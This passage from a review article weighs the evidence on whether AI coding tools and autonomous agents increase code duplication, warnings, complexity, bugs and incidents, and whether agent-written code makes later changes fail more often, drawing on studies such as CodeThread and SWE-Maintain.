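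The study's tool looks for matching text, so it would miss the reworded functions that Huang and colleagues found in agents' work. That can't explain the disagreement with GitClear, which also matches text. The disagreement probably has more to do with which code the study sampled. ChatGPT was the most common AI tool in the sample, and somebody who asks a chatbot for one function and labels the result as AI-written has probably checked that the project doesn't already have one. The same can't be assumed when an agent edits ten files on its own. The study is therefore weak evidence about agents, though it is good evidence that AI-written code need not be repetitive.

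### Is AI-written code rewritten sooner?

Mao and colleagues also followed the code after it entered the project. After a week, AI-written and human-written code differed little. Over 30 and 90 days, the commits with AI code had more follow-up changes, by more people, and were slightly more likely to need a fix. A small number of commits accounted for most of this. GitClear's two-week limit would miss much of an effect this delayed.

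Agents' pull requests give a more favourable picture. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tracked 26,283 merged pull requests from the AIDev collection for 90 days, and found that none of five agents needed more follow-up work per line than people did. The measure was:

churn = 100 × later commits to the pull request's most-changed file ÷ lines changed in the pull request

This formula gives larger pull requests lower scores for the same number of later commits. Two later commits give a score of 5 after a 40-line change and 0.5 after a 400-line change. Claude Code's median score was 0.5 and people's was 5.3, but Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines and people's had 52, so size could account for nearly the whole gap. Without dividing by changed lines, the differences were small. Files that Codex had changed received slightly more later commits than files that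 people had changed, and files that Copilot had changed received fewer.

Reverts, where a project undoes a change entirely, depend less on this arithmetic. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of humans' and 14.5% of Devin's. The tasks were not randomly assigned, so Codex may have had easier ones.

Researchers have been testing the hypothesis that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon replace it, which one group called the "disposable code" hypothesis. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as people's but needed more corrective maintenance. The follow-up by the group that named the hypothesis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), states in its subtitle that measurement choices decide the verdict.

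### How much of the trend comes from AI?

GitClear and GitKraken found that AI had assisted with a quarter of all commits. If that was also roughly the share in 2026, it allows a rough calculation. Suppose all commits are the same size and those without AI still duplicate code at the old rate. For duplication to rise by 81%, the AI-assisted commits would have to duplicate at *r* times the old rate, where

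0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × *r* = 1.81

This gives an *r* of about 4.2, which is hard to reconcile with GitClear's own finding that regular users copy at about the same rate as non-users.

The drop in moved lines is even harder to explain by AI-assisted commits alone. If those commits moved no code and the others didn't change, the total would fall by 25%, but GitClear reports a 70% drop. AI-assisted commits could produce the whole drop only if they contained 70% of all changed lines, which would make them seven times as large as other commits on average. Claude Code's pull requests are about that much larger than people's, but those of the other four agents are not. So either GitClear missed a lot of AI assistance, such as code pasted from a chatbot, or commits without AI also changed. AI could have caused that change too, if reviewing generated code leaves people no time for refactoring.

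Part of the 74% fall that GitClear reports in changes to old code may reflect a shift towards newer projects. AI makes it easier to start projects, and GitClear's customers may now include a larger share of start-ups. A project less than a year old has no code that has gone untouched for a year. Suppose 20% of the changes in established projects are to such old code. If new projects' share of all changes rises from 10% to 50%, the overall figure drops from 18% to 10%, even if nobody changes their habits. To produce the full 74% fall from the same starting point, new projects would have to account for about 77% of all changes, so project age is unlikely to explain all of it.

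The share of moved lines also falls when total output grows faster than the number of moved lines. If a team moves 100 lines a month before and after adopting AI but changes twice as many lines in total, its moved share halves. For this alone to explain the drop from 20.6% to 6.9%, total changes would have to triple. GitClear estimates that the median developer's productivity rose by only 9% between 2022 and 2025. Lines of code can grow faster than productivity, but the typical developer seems unlikely to have tripled their output.

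Following the same projects over time avoids some of these problems. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Sahraoui, 2026) compared 50 long-lived open-source projects before language models, after their arrival, and once agents were in use. Code within the Java projects became less similar, and the Python projects showed no significant change. This may be a weak test, because established open-source projects have used fairly little AI. Among the most widely used open-source packages, *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026, figures that exclude undeclared use.

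The timing is mixed too. Copy/pasting rose as AI tools spread, as expected if they were responsible. Churn rose mostly before 2024 and then levelled off, even though half of professional developers were using AI every day by 2025. Moved lines were apparently already declining between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

AI tools are probably responsible for part of the rise in duplication, perhaps a large part, because they make it so easy to produce a new version of existing code. The case for blaming them is weaker for the neglect of old code, where the mix of projects matters more, and weakest for churn. GitClear could considerably narrow the estimate of AI's contribution by publishing separate figures on duplicated and moved lines for AI-assisted and other commits in the same projects.

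## Do projects that adopt coding agents gain more warnings, complexity and defects?

GitClear mostly compared one year with another. A better way to isolate the effect of AI is to follow projects from before they adopted an AI tool until some months afterwards and compare them with similar projects that never adopted one. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Suppose one group of projects starts using an agent in June and a similar group doesn't. A static analysis tool counts the warnings in the average project of each group:

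| | May | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects that adopted the agent | 100 | 150 |
| Similar projects that did not | 80 | 100 |

The adopters' warnings rose by 50%, but the other projects' warnings rose by 25% without any agent. At that rate, the adopters would have had 125 warnings in December. They had 150, which is 20% more, and this difference is the method's estimate of the agent's effect.

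The calculation assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate if nobody had adopted the agent, though they can start at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before June, but not how the adopters would have grown afterwards without the agent.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to Cursor, a code editor whose AI can edit several files at once and run commands. They searched GitHub for Cursor configuration files and found 806 projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) that had added one between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same languages and had been similarly active in the preceding months.

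The researchers measured each project every month with SonarQube, a static analysis tool that reports warnings, duplicated lines and cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. Every branch and loop raises the score, and nested ones raise it more.

Adopters wrote three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months the researchers tracked. On average, adopters had an estimated 30% more warnings and 42% more complexity than they would have had without Cursor. The estimated 7% rise in the share of duplicated lines was too uncertain to rule out no change. SonarQube usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least ten statements repeat, so it would miss many of the short copies that GitClear counts.

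A project that writes more code will normally have more warnings, even if the code is no worse. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second kind of model that accounts for each project's changing size. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. They conclude that much of the rise in warnings came from writing more code. This is some evidence that agents don't drop the conventions static analysis can detect, because dropping them should produce more warnings in the same amount of code.

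He and colleagues also sorted a sample of the adopters' new warnings by type. These are some of the monthly averages per project:

| Type of warning | Before Cursor | After Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming | 12.2 | 33.5 |
| Leftovers, such as unused variables | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Error handling | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Error-handling warnings relate most closely to safety conventions, since they cover problems such as empty catch blocks, which hide errors. They rose by 22%, while total new warnings rose by 84%. Security warnings roughly doubled, from a low level. The increase seems to have been mostly in warnings about untidy code, but this is tentative because the sample has no comparison group and technical limits kept the researchers from collecting every warning.

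### Did the complexity slow projects down?

Lehman expected growing complexity to slow a project's growth. He and colleagues tested this with their second kind of model, which estimates how complexity in one month affects the number of lines added in the next. Other things being equal, its main result amounts to:

lines added next month = usual number × (complexity ÷ usual complexity)^(−0.718)

A project would add about 22% fewer lines if its complexity were 42% above its usual level, and about 39% fewer if its complexity doubled. The paper's text gives a 64.5% drop for a doubling, which doesn't match the coefficient in its table. A project with 30% more warnings would add about 14% fewer lines (the exponent for warnings is −0.588).

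These effects are substantial but too small to explain why the burst of output ended after two months. According to the same model, complexity would have to reach about four times its usual level to cancel the boost from Cursor. He and his colleagues think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a team that has just built a large feature may spend the next month testing it.

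### How reliable are the Cursor estimates?

The configuration file is weak evidence of when, or whether, a project adopted Cursor. It shows that somebody tried the tool, but that person may have soon stopped using it, and the other contributors may never have used it. Developers can also use Cursor without committing a configuration file, so some of the comparison projects may have been using it too. Of the projects counted as adopters, 382 showed signs of other AI tools, mainly GitHub Copilot.

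Most of these errors would make the effect look smaller than it is. He and colleagues found larger increases in warnings and complexity where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, as we would expect if Cursor caused the increases. But the date could also make the effect look larger than it is. A team that decides to rebuild its product might install Cursor and write its configuration file that same week. The method would then attribute the complexity added by the rebuilding to Cursor, and no check on the earlier months would reveal the mistake.

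A more serious doubt comes from the appendix, where He and colleagues repeat the analysis with two other ways of estimating the effect:

| Change after adoption | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
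| Duplicated share | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

The second method is older and can give biased results when projects adopt a tool at different times. The third avoids this bias by estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averaging. He and colleagues point out that many of these monthly groups are small, which makes the estimates noisy. They also note that the third method doesn't adjust for changes after adoption, such as growth in the codebase.

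Noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the third method's standard errors make its results compatible with a rise of only up to about 14% in warnings and 20% in complexity, well below the main estimates. All three methods indicate that Cursor increased output, but the evidence that it made code more complex depends on which method is right. He and colleagues ask readers to treat the quality results with caution.

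### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the study with agents that open their own pull requests. It dated adoption from a project's first such pull request and included only projects with at least ten. These pull requests are much better evidence of use than a configuration file, because they show that an agent wrote code for the project.

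They also separated projects with no trace of an AI editor from projects that had used one before their first agent:

| Change after adopting agents | No AI editor (401 projects) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |
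| Duplicated share | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |
| Comment lines as a share of code | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

Agents increased output only in projects that were new to AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects with earlier AI use had already made the easy gains. Those projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68 for projects new to AI, and a busy project may have less capacity to review a lot of new code.

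The second column looks worse for agents than the first because complexity rose without any gain in output. If this is right, more code can't explain the rise. But the column covers 117 adopters and only 73 comparison projects, and complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before adoption. Agents can't have caused that unless people were using them before the first labelled pull request. Some of the 43% probably reflects changes that were already under way.

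The increase in warnings is also less consistent than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues report that warnings rose by about 18% in both groups, but the estimate for the second group is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

The extra comments may record some of the reasons behind the code, but nobody checked what they contained, and many may only restate the line below them.

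### Nearly half a million issues

The largest count of problems in AI-written code comes from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,579 commits with an explicit trace of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis on the files each commit changed, just before and after the commit, to identify the issues it introduced. They then checked whether each issue was still in the project's latest version.

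They found 484,366 introduced issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor structure or style that make code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, such as the use of a variable that doesn't exist, and 4.7% were security issues. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version.

These totals are hard to interpret without similar figures for people. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue. If people's commits did so just as often, the study would mostly show that AI tools write a lot of code. Liu and colleagues decided against a human comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a sample of "human" commits would contain an unknown amount of AI code. That is a fair reason, but it leaves open the main question of whether AI commits introduce issues more often than human ones.

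The survival rate has the same problem. People leave many warnings unfixed, sometimes on purpose, as Google's engineers do with old code that works. Of the issues more than nine months old, 22.8% survived, about the same as the 21.3% of those less than three months old. Projects may fix most issues quickly or not at all, although the older commits also came from a different mix of projects and tools. Some issues disappeared only because somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

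The study does make one useful comparison, between the issues that AI commits added and those they removed. The commits introduced 432,748 code smells and removed 439,817, a slight improvement. But they introduced more correctness issues than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues. An agent that tidies names and unused variables while adding unsafe file paths could reduce the total number of issues and still make the program more dangerous.

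The most common single issue was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. Such code catches far more errors than the programmer expects, as the Django file lock did. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage of code that loads a data file and, if anything goes wrong, continues without reporting the error. The developers fixed it within hours. Broad handling is sometimes right, for instance at the top level of a program that has to keep running, and about 14% of the issues that Liu and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms.

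An omission can also stay harmless for a long time. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no timeout to one of crewAI's search tools, so the program may wait forever if the server never answers. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get the missing comparison. The researchers plan to take issues that people fixed before 2021, return each project to its state before the fix, and have agents fix the same issues. The human fixes would be free of AI code, and people and agents would have done the same task. So far they have published only the plan. The models may have seen the human fixes in their training data, which could make the agents' work resemble human work more than it would on a new problem.

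### Results that point in different directions

Other studies do compare agents with people, and the comparison can reverse the impression that the agents' figures give on their own. Kraishan, whose figures on churn and reverts favoured most agents, also searched the added code for eight kinds of security weakness, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. People were more than twice as likely to leave a password or key in the code. Claude Code was the exception among the agents, with a weakness in 9.5% of its pull requests, but its pull requests were also several times larger than anyone else's.

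Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found the opposite. They followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents introduced 14% more security warnings per line of code than people did, and 51% more of the severe ones. Kraishan searched for simple text patterns in pull requests up to July 2025, and more than half of those pull requests came from Codex. Xia and Miller used a more sophisticated tool and later commits, and they counted warnings, while Kraishan checked only whether a change contained any. Either the methods or the mix of agents could explain the difference.

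Project size also seems to matter. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) compared trends in 1,091 Python projects before and after generative AI came into wide use. Code-level debt began to grow faster in small and medium projects but stayed stable in large ones. The large projects reduced their architectural debt faster than before, but their design debt grew. Large projects may have more reviewers and stricter checks, which would fit this pattern. However, like GitClear, the study compares periods, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

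*Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares the work of agents and people in 321,986 pull requests. Code that agents had changed was more likely to contain code smells after the merge, and developers returned to it more often over the next two months. On other measures of maintainability, the typical change was about the same for agents and people.

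These studies moderately support the claim that projects become more complex after adopting agents, but the evidence on warnings per line is mixed. None of the studies found the steep, general decline in quality that we would expect from the argument about maintenance costs if agents dropped every convention with a delayed benefit.

### Bug fixes

A bug fix is stronger evidence of a fault than a warning, because somebody thought the problem worth repairing. Xia and Miller tracked every line that agents and people added to the 182 projects they studied until a later commit changed or deleted it. They then classified those later commits by purpose. Agents' lines lasted about as long as people's overall, but bug fixes changed or deleted agents' lines at a 51% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed or deleted 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

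The true difference could be from 6% to 116%, so the direction is more certain than the size. Xia and Miller compared code within the same project and controlled for file type, but not for task difficulty. If developers give agents more new features and keep small adjustments for themselves, agents' lines would need more fixes even if agents were as careful as developers.

They also found that the odds of a commit being a repair rose by about 8% in the month after agents' share of a project's code grew by ten percentage points. If 20% of commits were repairs before, that share would rise to about 21.3%. Agents did nearly half of the bug fixing on lines that agents had written, but the share of people's commits that were repairs also rose.

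*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people, all from popular Python projects, and its results were more favourable to agents. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences were not significant. If agents made larger changes, a count per pull request would normally favour people, because larger changes have more room for bugs. The two studies cover different projects and periods, and it isn't clear which is more representative.

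### Warnings are not failures

Neither warnings nor complexity scores would have revealed the problem in the billing function. A static analysis tool can't detect that a missing currency is dangerous, and removing the check removes a branch, so the complexity score would have improved.

An agent that adds input checks everywhere will also raise a program's complexity, because every check is another branch. Some of the 42% increase in complexity that He and colleagues attribute to Cursor could come from such protective checks. They did not separate the branches that check input from those that only make the code harder to read.

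To find out whether software fails more often, researchers need records of what happened after people started using it. The largest such set is in Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros AI sells software that monitors engineering work. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest use of AI and the two with the highest:

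| Measure | Change from low to high use of AI |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |

The report's most striking figure, in the first row, doesn't fit the others. If the number of developers stays the same, 58% more incidents per team and 16% more merged pull requests per developer imply about 36% more incidents per pull request. Faros AI doesn't explain the gap. The rows may come from different sets of teams, since not every company records everything, or a few teams that started with very few incidents may have raised the average. The bug figures are consistent with each other, because 54% more bugs and 16% more pull requests per developer imply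 about 33% more bugs per pull request, close to the 29% reported.

Pull requests also became much larger. Dividing 1.29 by 1.51 gives 0.85, so there may have been about 15% fewer bugs per changed line, though customers care about the number of bugs rather than the rate. The 15% figure is a rough calculation from averages, and Faros AI says it has not yet examined the effect of size.

The comparison has no control group. A team's quarters of low AI use will mostly be its earlier ones, and since then the company may have gained customers, launched products or begun to record incidents more carefully. Faros AI also reports only the measures that had a statistically significant relation to AI use, which leaves out those that stayed the same. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the figures describe developers using AI tools, often in an agent mode, more than agents working alone.

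It is still the best evidence here that failures in use have increased. A 58% rise in monthly incidents would matter to any company, whatever the cause. So much more code, with less of it reviewed, probably had some effect.

The 2025 report from DORA, a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software, concluded from surveys that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practice gives some protection. Faros AI contrasts this with its own results, which showed the same deterioration in teams with strong practices as in the rest. It argues that surveys record how developers feel, and that developers feel productive long before the incidents occur. That may be so, but incident records are also biased, because well-run teams tend to report more of what goes wrong.

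### From a dropped convention to a failure

None of these studies traces a failure in use back to a convention that an agent dropped. The closest statistical link is in Xia and Miller's data. For each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, agents' lines had about 6% more later changes, relative to people's lines. This counts all changes, not only repairs, and projects that skip review probably differ in other ways. The model's six project characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

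The same model does not support the idea that testing protects projects from agents' mistakes. Xia and Miller write that weak testing seemed to make things worse, though not significantly. Their table shows the opposite, with more rework of agents' lines in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, but the estimate is too uncertain to mean much either way.

Some of the cases Liu and colleagues describe are real failures. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin passed a variable, `cache`, that did not exist, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a plain number in a test script with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, but never defined it. The script failed until a maintainer added the definition about three weeks later.

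Both are ordinary mistakes that running the affected line once would have exposed. The second came from trying to follow the convention of naming constants so the next programmer knows what each number is for. The silent error handling in ArchiveBox is a better example of a dropped convention, but Liu and colleagues report no harm from it before the developers fixed it.

To link incidents to coding agents, somebody would have to start from an incident, find the change that caused it, identify the missing protection, and establish whether an agent removed it or never wrote it. They would then have to do the same for changes made by people, to see whether agents are responsible for more than their share. The SEC traced the Knight Capital incident to the change and the missing protection, but a firm that has only sent out a few wrong invoices is more likely to refund the customers and restore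 the check without investigating further.

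## Do later changes fail more often when they build on agent-written code?

Researchers can test whether agent-written code causes later failures on a single programming task. They have an agent attempt the same later task twice, once starting from code that people wrote and once from code that an agent wrote, and run the same tests on both results. If the agent fails more often when it starts from agent-written code, the cause is either the starting code or chance. Nobody can run this comparison on a company's past year, because that would require replaying the year with people writing the code instead.

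Measuring how often later changes fail is the most direct test of technical debt, because technical debt is extra work on later changes. Warnings and complexity scores are only indirect signs that later changes will be harder. Bug-fix rates are a more direct measure, but people and agents usually wrote the code for different tasks, which makes their rates hard to compare.

### CodeThread

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran this test with a method they call CodeThread. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and similar collections of real programming problems, and turns each task into two stages:

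1. The researchers delete the contents of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs.
2. A language model that can see the original functions describes what each one should do.
3. An agent writes the functions again from that description.
4. The researchers keep the task only if the agent's version passes every test that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's problem.
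5. The agent tries to solve that problem starting from the original code, and separately starting from its own version.

As far as the existing tests can tell, the two starting points do the same thing. Patel and colleagues used four models and four benchmarks, covering ten programming languages. Here is how much each model's resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when it started from its own code instead of people's:

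| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The bottom row and most of the task counts are calculated from the percentages that Patel and colleagues report. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7, which solved 34 fewer of the 259 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The FeatBench figures are based on only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is two tasks and Claude's gain of 6.2 is one. The main exception to the overall decline is GPT-5, which solved 187 of the 406 tasks from either starting point. The average loss over the four models was 5.5 points, and it was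 largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1).

Each model had only one attempt at a task from each starting point, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance. Across all models and tasks, the two attempts ended differently in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on human code in 64.3% of these cases and only on its own code in the other 35.7%. Chance alone should give a roughly even split, so the difference is almost certainly real.

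### Altered contracts

Patel and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the cases where only the human code led to success. They fitted a logistic model to the 405 of 454 cases with full data. The model estimates how much each feature of a case multiplies the odds of an outcome, and a multiplier of 1 means the feature makes no difference.

| Feature | Multiplies the odds that only the human-based attempt succeeded by | 95% range |
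| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's first-stage code changed an input or error contract | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| The second-stage change added more lines on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solved the task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |
| The agent's first-stage code was longer | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| It had more possible routes through it | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| It scored higher for cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |

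If human and agent code were otherwise equally likely to be the successful starting point, a changed contract would raise the human code's chance from 50% to about 65%. No standard measure of the first-stage code's length or complexity predicted anything, although the ranges are wide enough that a moderate effect is still possible. The length of the second-stage change predicted failure, but the agent writes that change after it inherits the code, so extra length may be a sign that the agent was having difficulty.

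A changed contract means that the agent's version accepted different inputs, silently substituted a value, or reported errors differently. In one Python project, the original function rejected a call with two lists, while the agent's version accepted it and built a result. The later change edited another function, so the check stayed missing, and a test that expected the call to raise an error failed. In a C program, the original `clusterManagerMoveSlot` function returned zero on failure so that its caller could detect the failure. The agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on.

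Like the missing currency check in the billing function, these differences got past the first-stage tests. But changing a contract doesn't always mean removing a protection. In a TypeScript project, the agent gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original didn't have. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine follow-up tests failed. The 1.83 figure covers added checks as well as removed ones, so it measures the effect of departing from what other code expects and is only weak evidence about whether agents tend to leave protections out.

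A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labeled which contracts had changed. A person checked 50 of its labels and found that 48 correctly distinguished contract changes from everything else. Labels from a second model gave a similar multiplier of 1.70.

The link to individual failures is much weaker. Patel and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4 Pro examine 262 cases where only the human-based attempt succeeded and the agent's first-stage code differed in more than style. The difference remained after the second stage in 86% of cases, but the model could trace the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%). Some of those 54 may involve other differences, such as the form of a returned value, so changed contracts explain at most about a fifth of these failures. Nearly three quarters failed for reasons nobody has identified.

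CodeThread's design also puts agents at some disadvantage. They had to rebuild each function from another model's description, which listed the errors to raise and the unusual inputs to handle. If the description left out a check, an agent could only guess that it had existed, but the people who wrote the later tests knew the original code.

Dropping rewrites that failed existing tests makes the agents look better, but dropping rewrites that had already solved the later problem makes them look worse, because it removes cases where the agent's code was better than the original. Patel and colleagues write that the second filter kept a large majority of tasks. However, their tables list only 186 to 233 of the 441 suitable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model, so the two filters together removed about half.

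### SWE-Maintain

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, tests agents on ordinary maintenance, whereas CodeThread has them rebuild code that already existed. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks each, drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once on top of its own. Each attempt starts a new session, so the agent inherits only the code.

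The researchers first confirmed that the developers' solutions pass the tests for all earlier tasks at every step, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if any other earlier test fails in an agent's sequence, the agent's code must be responsible.

Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own code, and this held for all ten combinations of system and model. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, which suggests that chance explains little of the loss.

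The loss was much larger, 14.0 points, when success also required the tests for earlier tasks to pass. To find out why, Pan and colleagues split the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed any of those tests before the new task began:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
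| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed the earlier tests. A small difference remained on the new task alone, but it could easily be chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave is mainly failing tests, and that agent-written code that passes those tests is as good a starting point for the next agent as the developers' own code.

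"Debt" may be the wrong word for much of this, though. On average, agents completed only 43% of the first tasks in their own sequences, so most second tasks built on unfinished work. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, the tests failed because of missing names or mismatched inputs, and some of those tests may require names that the developers happened to choose. The classification doesn't separate features the agent never built from regressions.

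The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they couldn't see that the code they inherited was failing them. In one sequence, an agent had to make python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, accept input as a string. It split the string into lines, which removed the line endings, and a hidden test failed. The next task needed the same operation elsewhere. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but repeated its earlier mistake when starting from its own. A person who couldn't see the failing test might well have done the same.

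Pan and colleagues sensibly advise teams to run the tests for earlier tasks after every change an agent makes, but their experiment doesn't measure how much this would help. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin point out that Pan and colleagues selected the sequences with passing tests instead of repairing a random set of failing ones. The tasks in the passing group follow an agent's earlier success, and agents also did far better on these tasks when they started from the developers' code.

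### Why do the two experiments disagree?

The average losses are almost identical, at 5.5 points in CodeThread and 5.6 in SWE-Maintain. But all of the agents' first-stage code in CodeThread had passed its tests, and in SWE-Maintain, first-stage code that passed its tests caused no detectable loss.

Chance could explain part of the disagreement. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, their estimate for the new task alone ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6. A rough calculation over all CodeThread attempts gives a loss of 3.5 to 6.7 points, but the true range is probably wider because the calculation treats the attempts as independent and they are not fully independent. A loss of slightly under four points would fit both experiments.

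Another explanation is that the agents' first-stage work was more like a rewrite in CodeThread and more like routine upkeep in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread's agents had to replace whole functions they couldn't see, including any checks added over the years. SWE-Maintain's agents edited code they could see, on tasks where the developers typically changed 17 lines, so the old checks stayed in place unless an agent removed them.

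The tests also differed. CodeThread used each project's existing tests to check whether the rebuilt functions were equivalent, but those tests weren't written to catch every change in a function's contract. SWE-Maintain used hidden tests for each task's stated requirements, and reviewers had matched those tests to the instructions. Passing them is better evidence that the earlier change did what was requested, although it doesn't rule out other damage.

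CodeThread's second task mostly involved functions the agent had just rebuilt, so any oddity in them was likely to affect that task. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were independent of the earlier ones, and 78 didn't change any file that the developers had changed before. Its projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and it left out pure refactoring, the kind of task on which CodeThread found the largest loss.

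Newer models may also write code that is easier to build on. SWE-Maintain used more recent models than CodeThread, and even in CodeThread, GPT-5 had no overall loss. But the two experiments have no model in common, so we can't tell how much their results differ because the models improved and how much because the tasks were different.

One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows that code can pass its tests and still cause later failures. An agent had to make `parse_crontab`, a library for reading schedules, work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer had defined `xrange` once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places that the task exercised, and its code passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code from the project's history used `xrange` elsewhere, and on the third task, which was about days of the week, 8 of 10 tests failed because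 the name was undefined.

This is very close to what Cunningham meant by debt, and to the convention of defining a thing once. It also shows an unavoidable bias in both experiments, because the later human code fit the earlier human code. If an agent had maintained the project all along, nobody would have written new code that depended on the missing definition.

The best guess is that, in ordinary maintenance, agent-written code that passes good tests is only slightly worse to build on, if at all. The risk seems greater when an agent replaces old code whose checks nobody has tested. Researchers could test this by repeating CodeThread with added tests for the original functions' contracts. If the loss disappeared, untested behaviour would be the likely cause. If it remained, something about the code itself must make later work harder.

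### Longer sequences

Two or three tasks may be too few for small problems to build up. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs from scratch and then extended them through three to eight stages. One of the 36 programs is a code search tool that handles only Python files at first. Later stages add five other languages, so an agent that builds Python into everything at the start has a lot to undo. The agents see a specification with examples but never the tests, and each stage starts in a fresh session.

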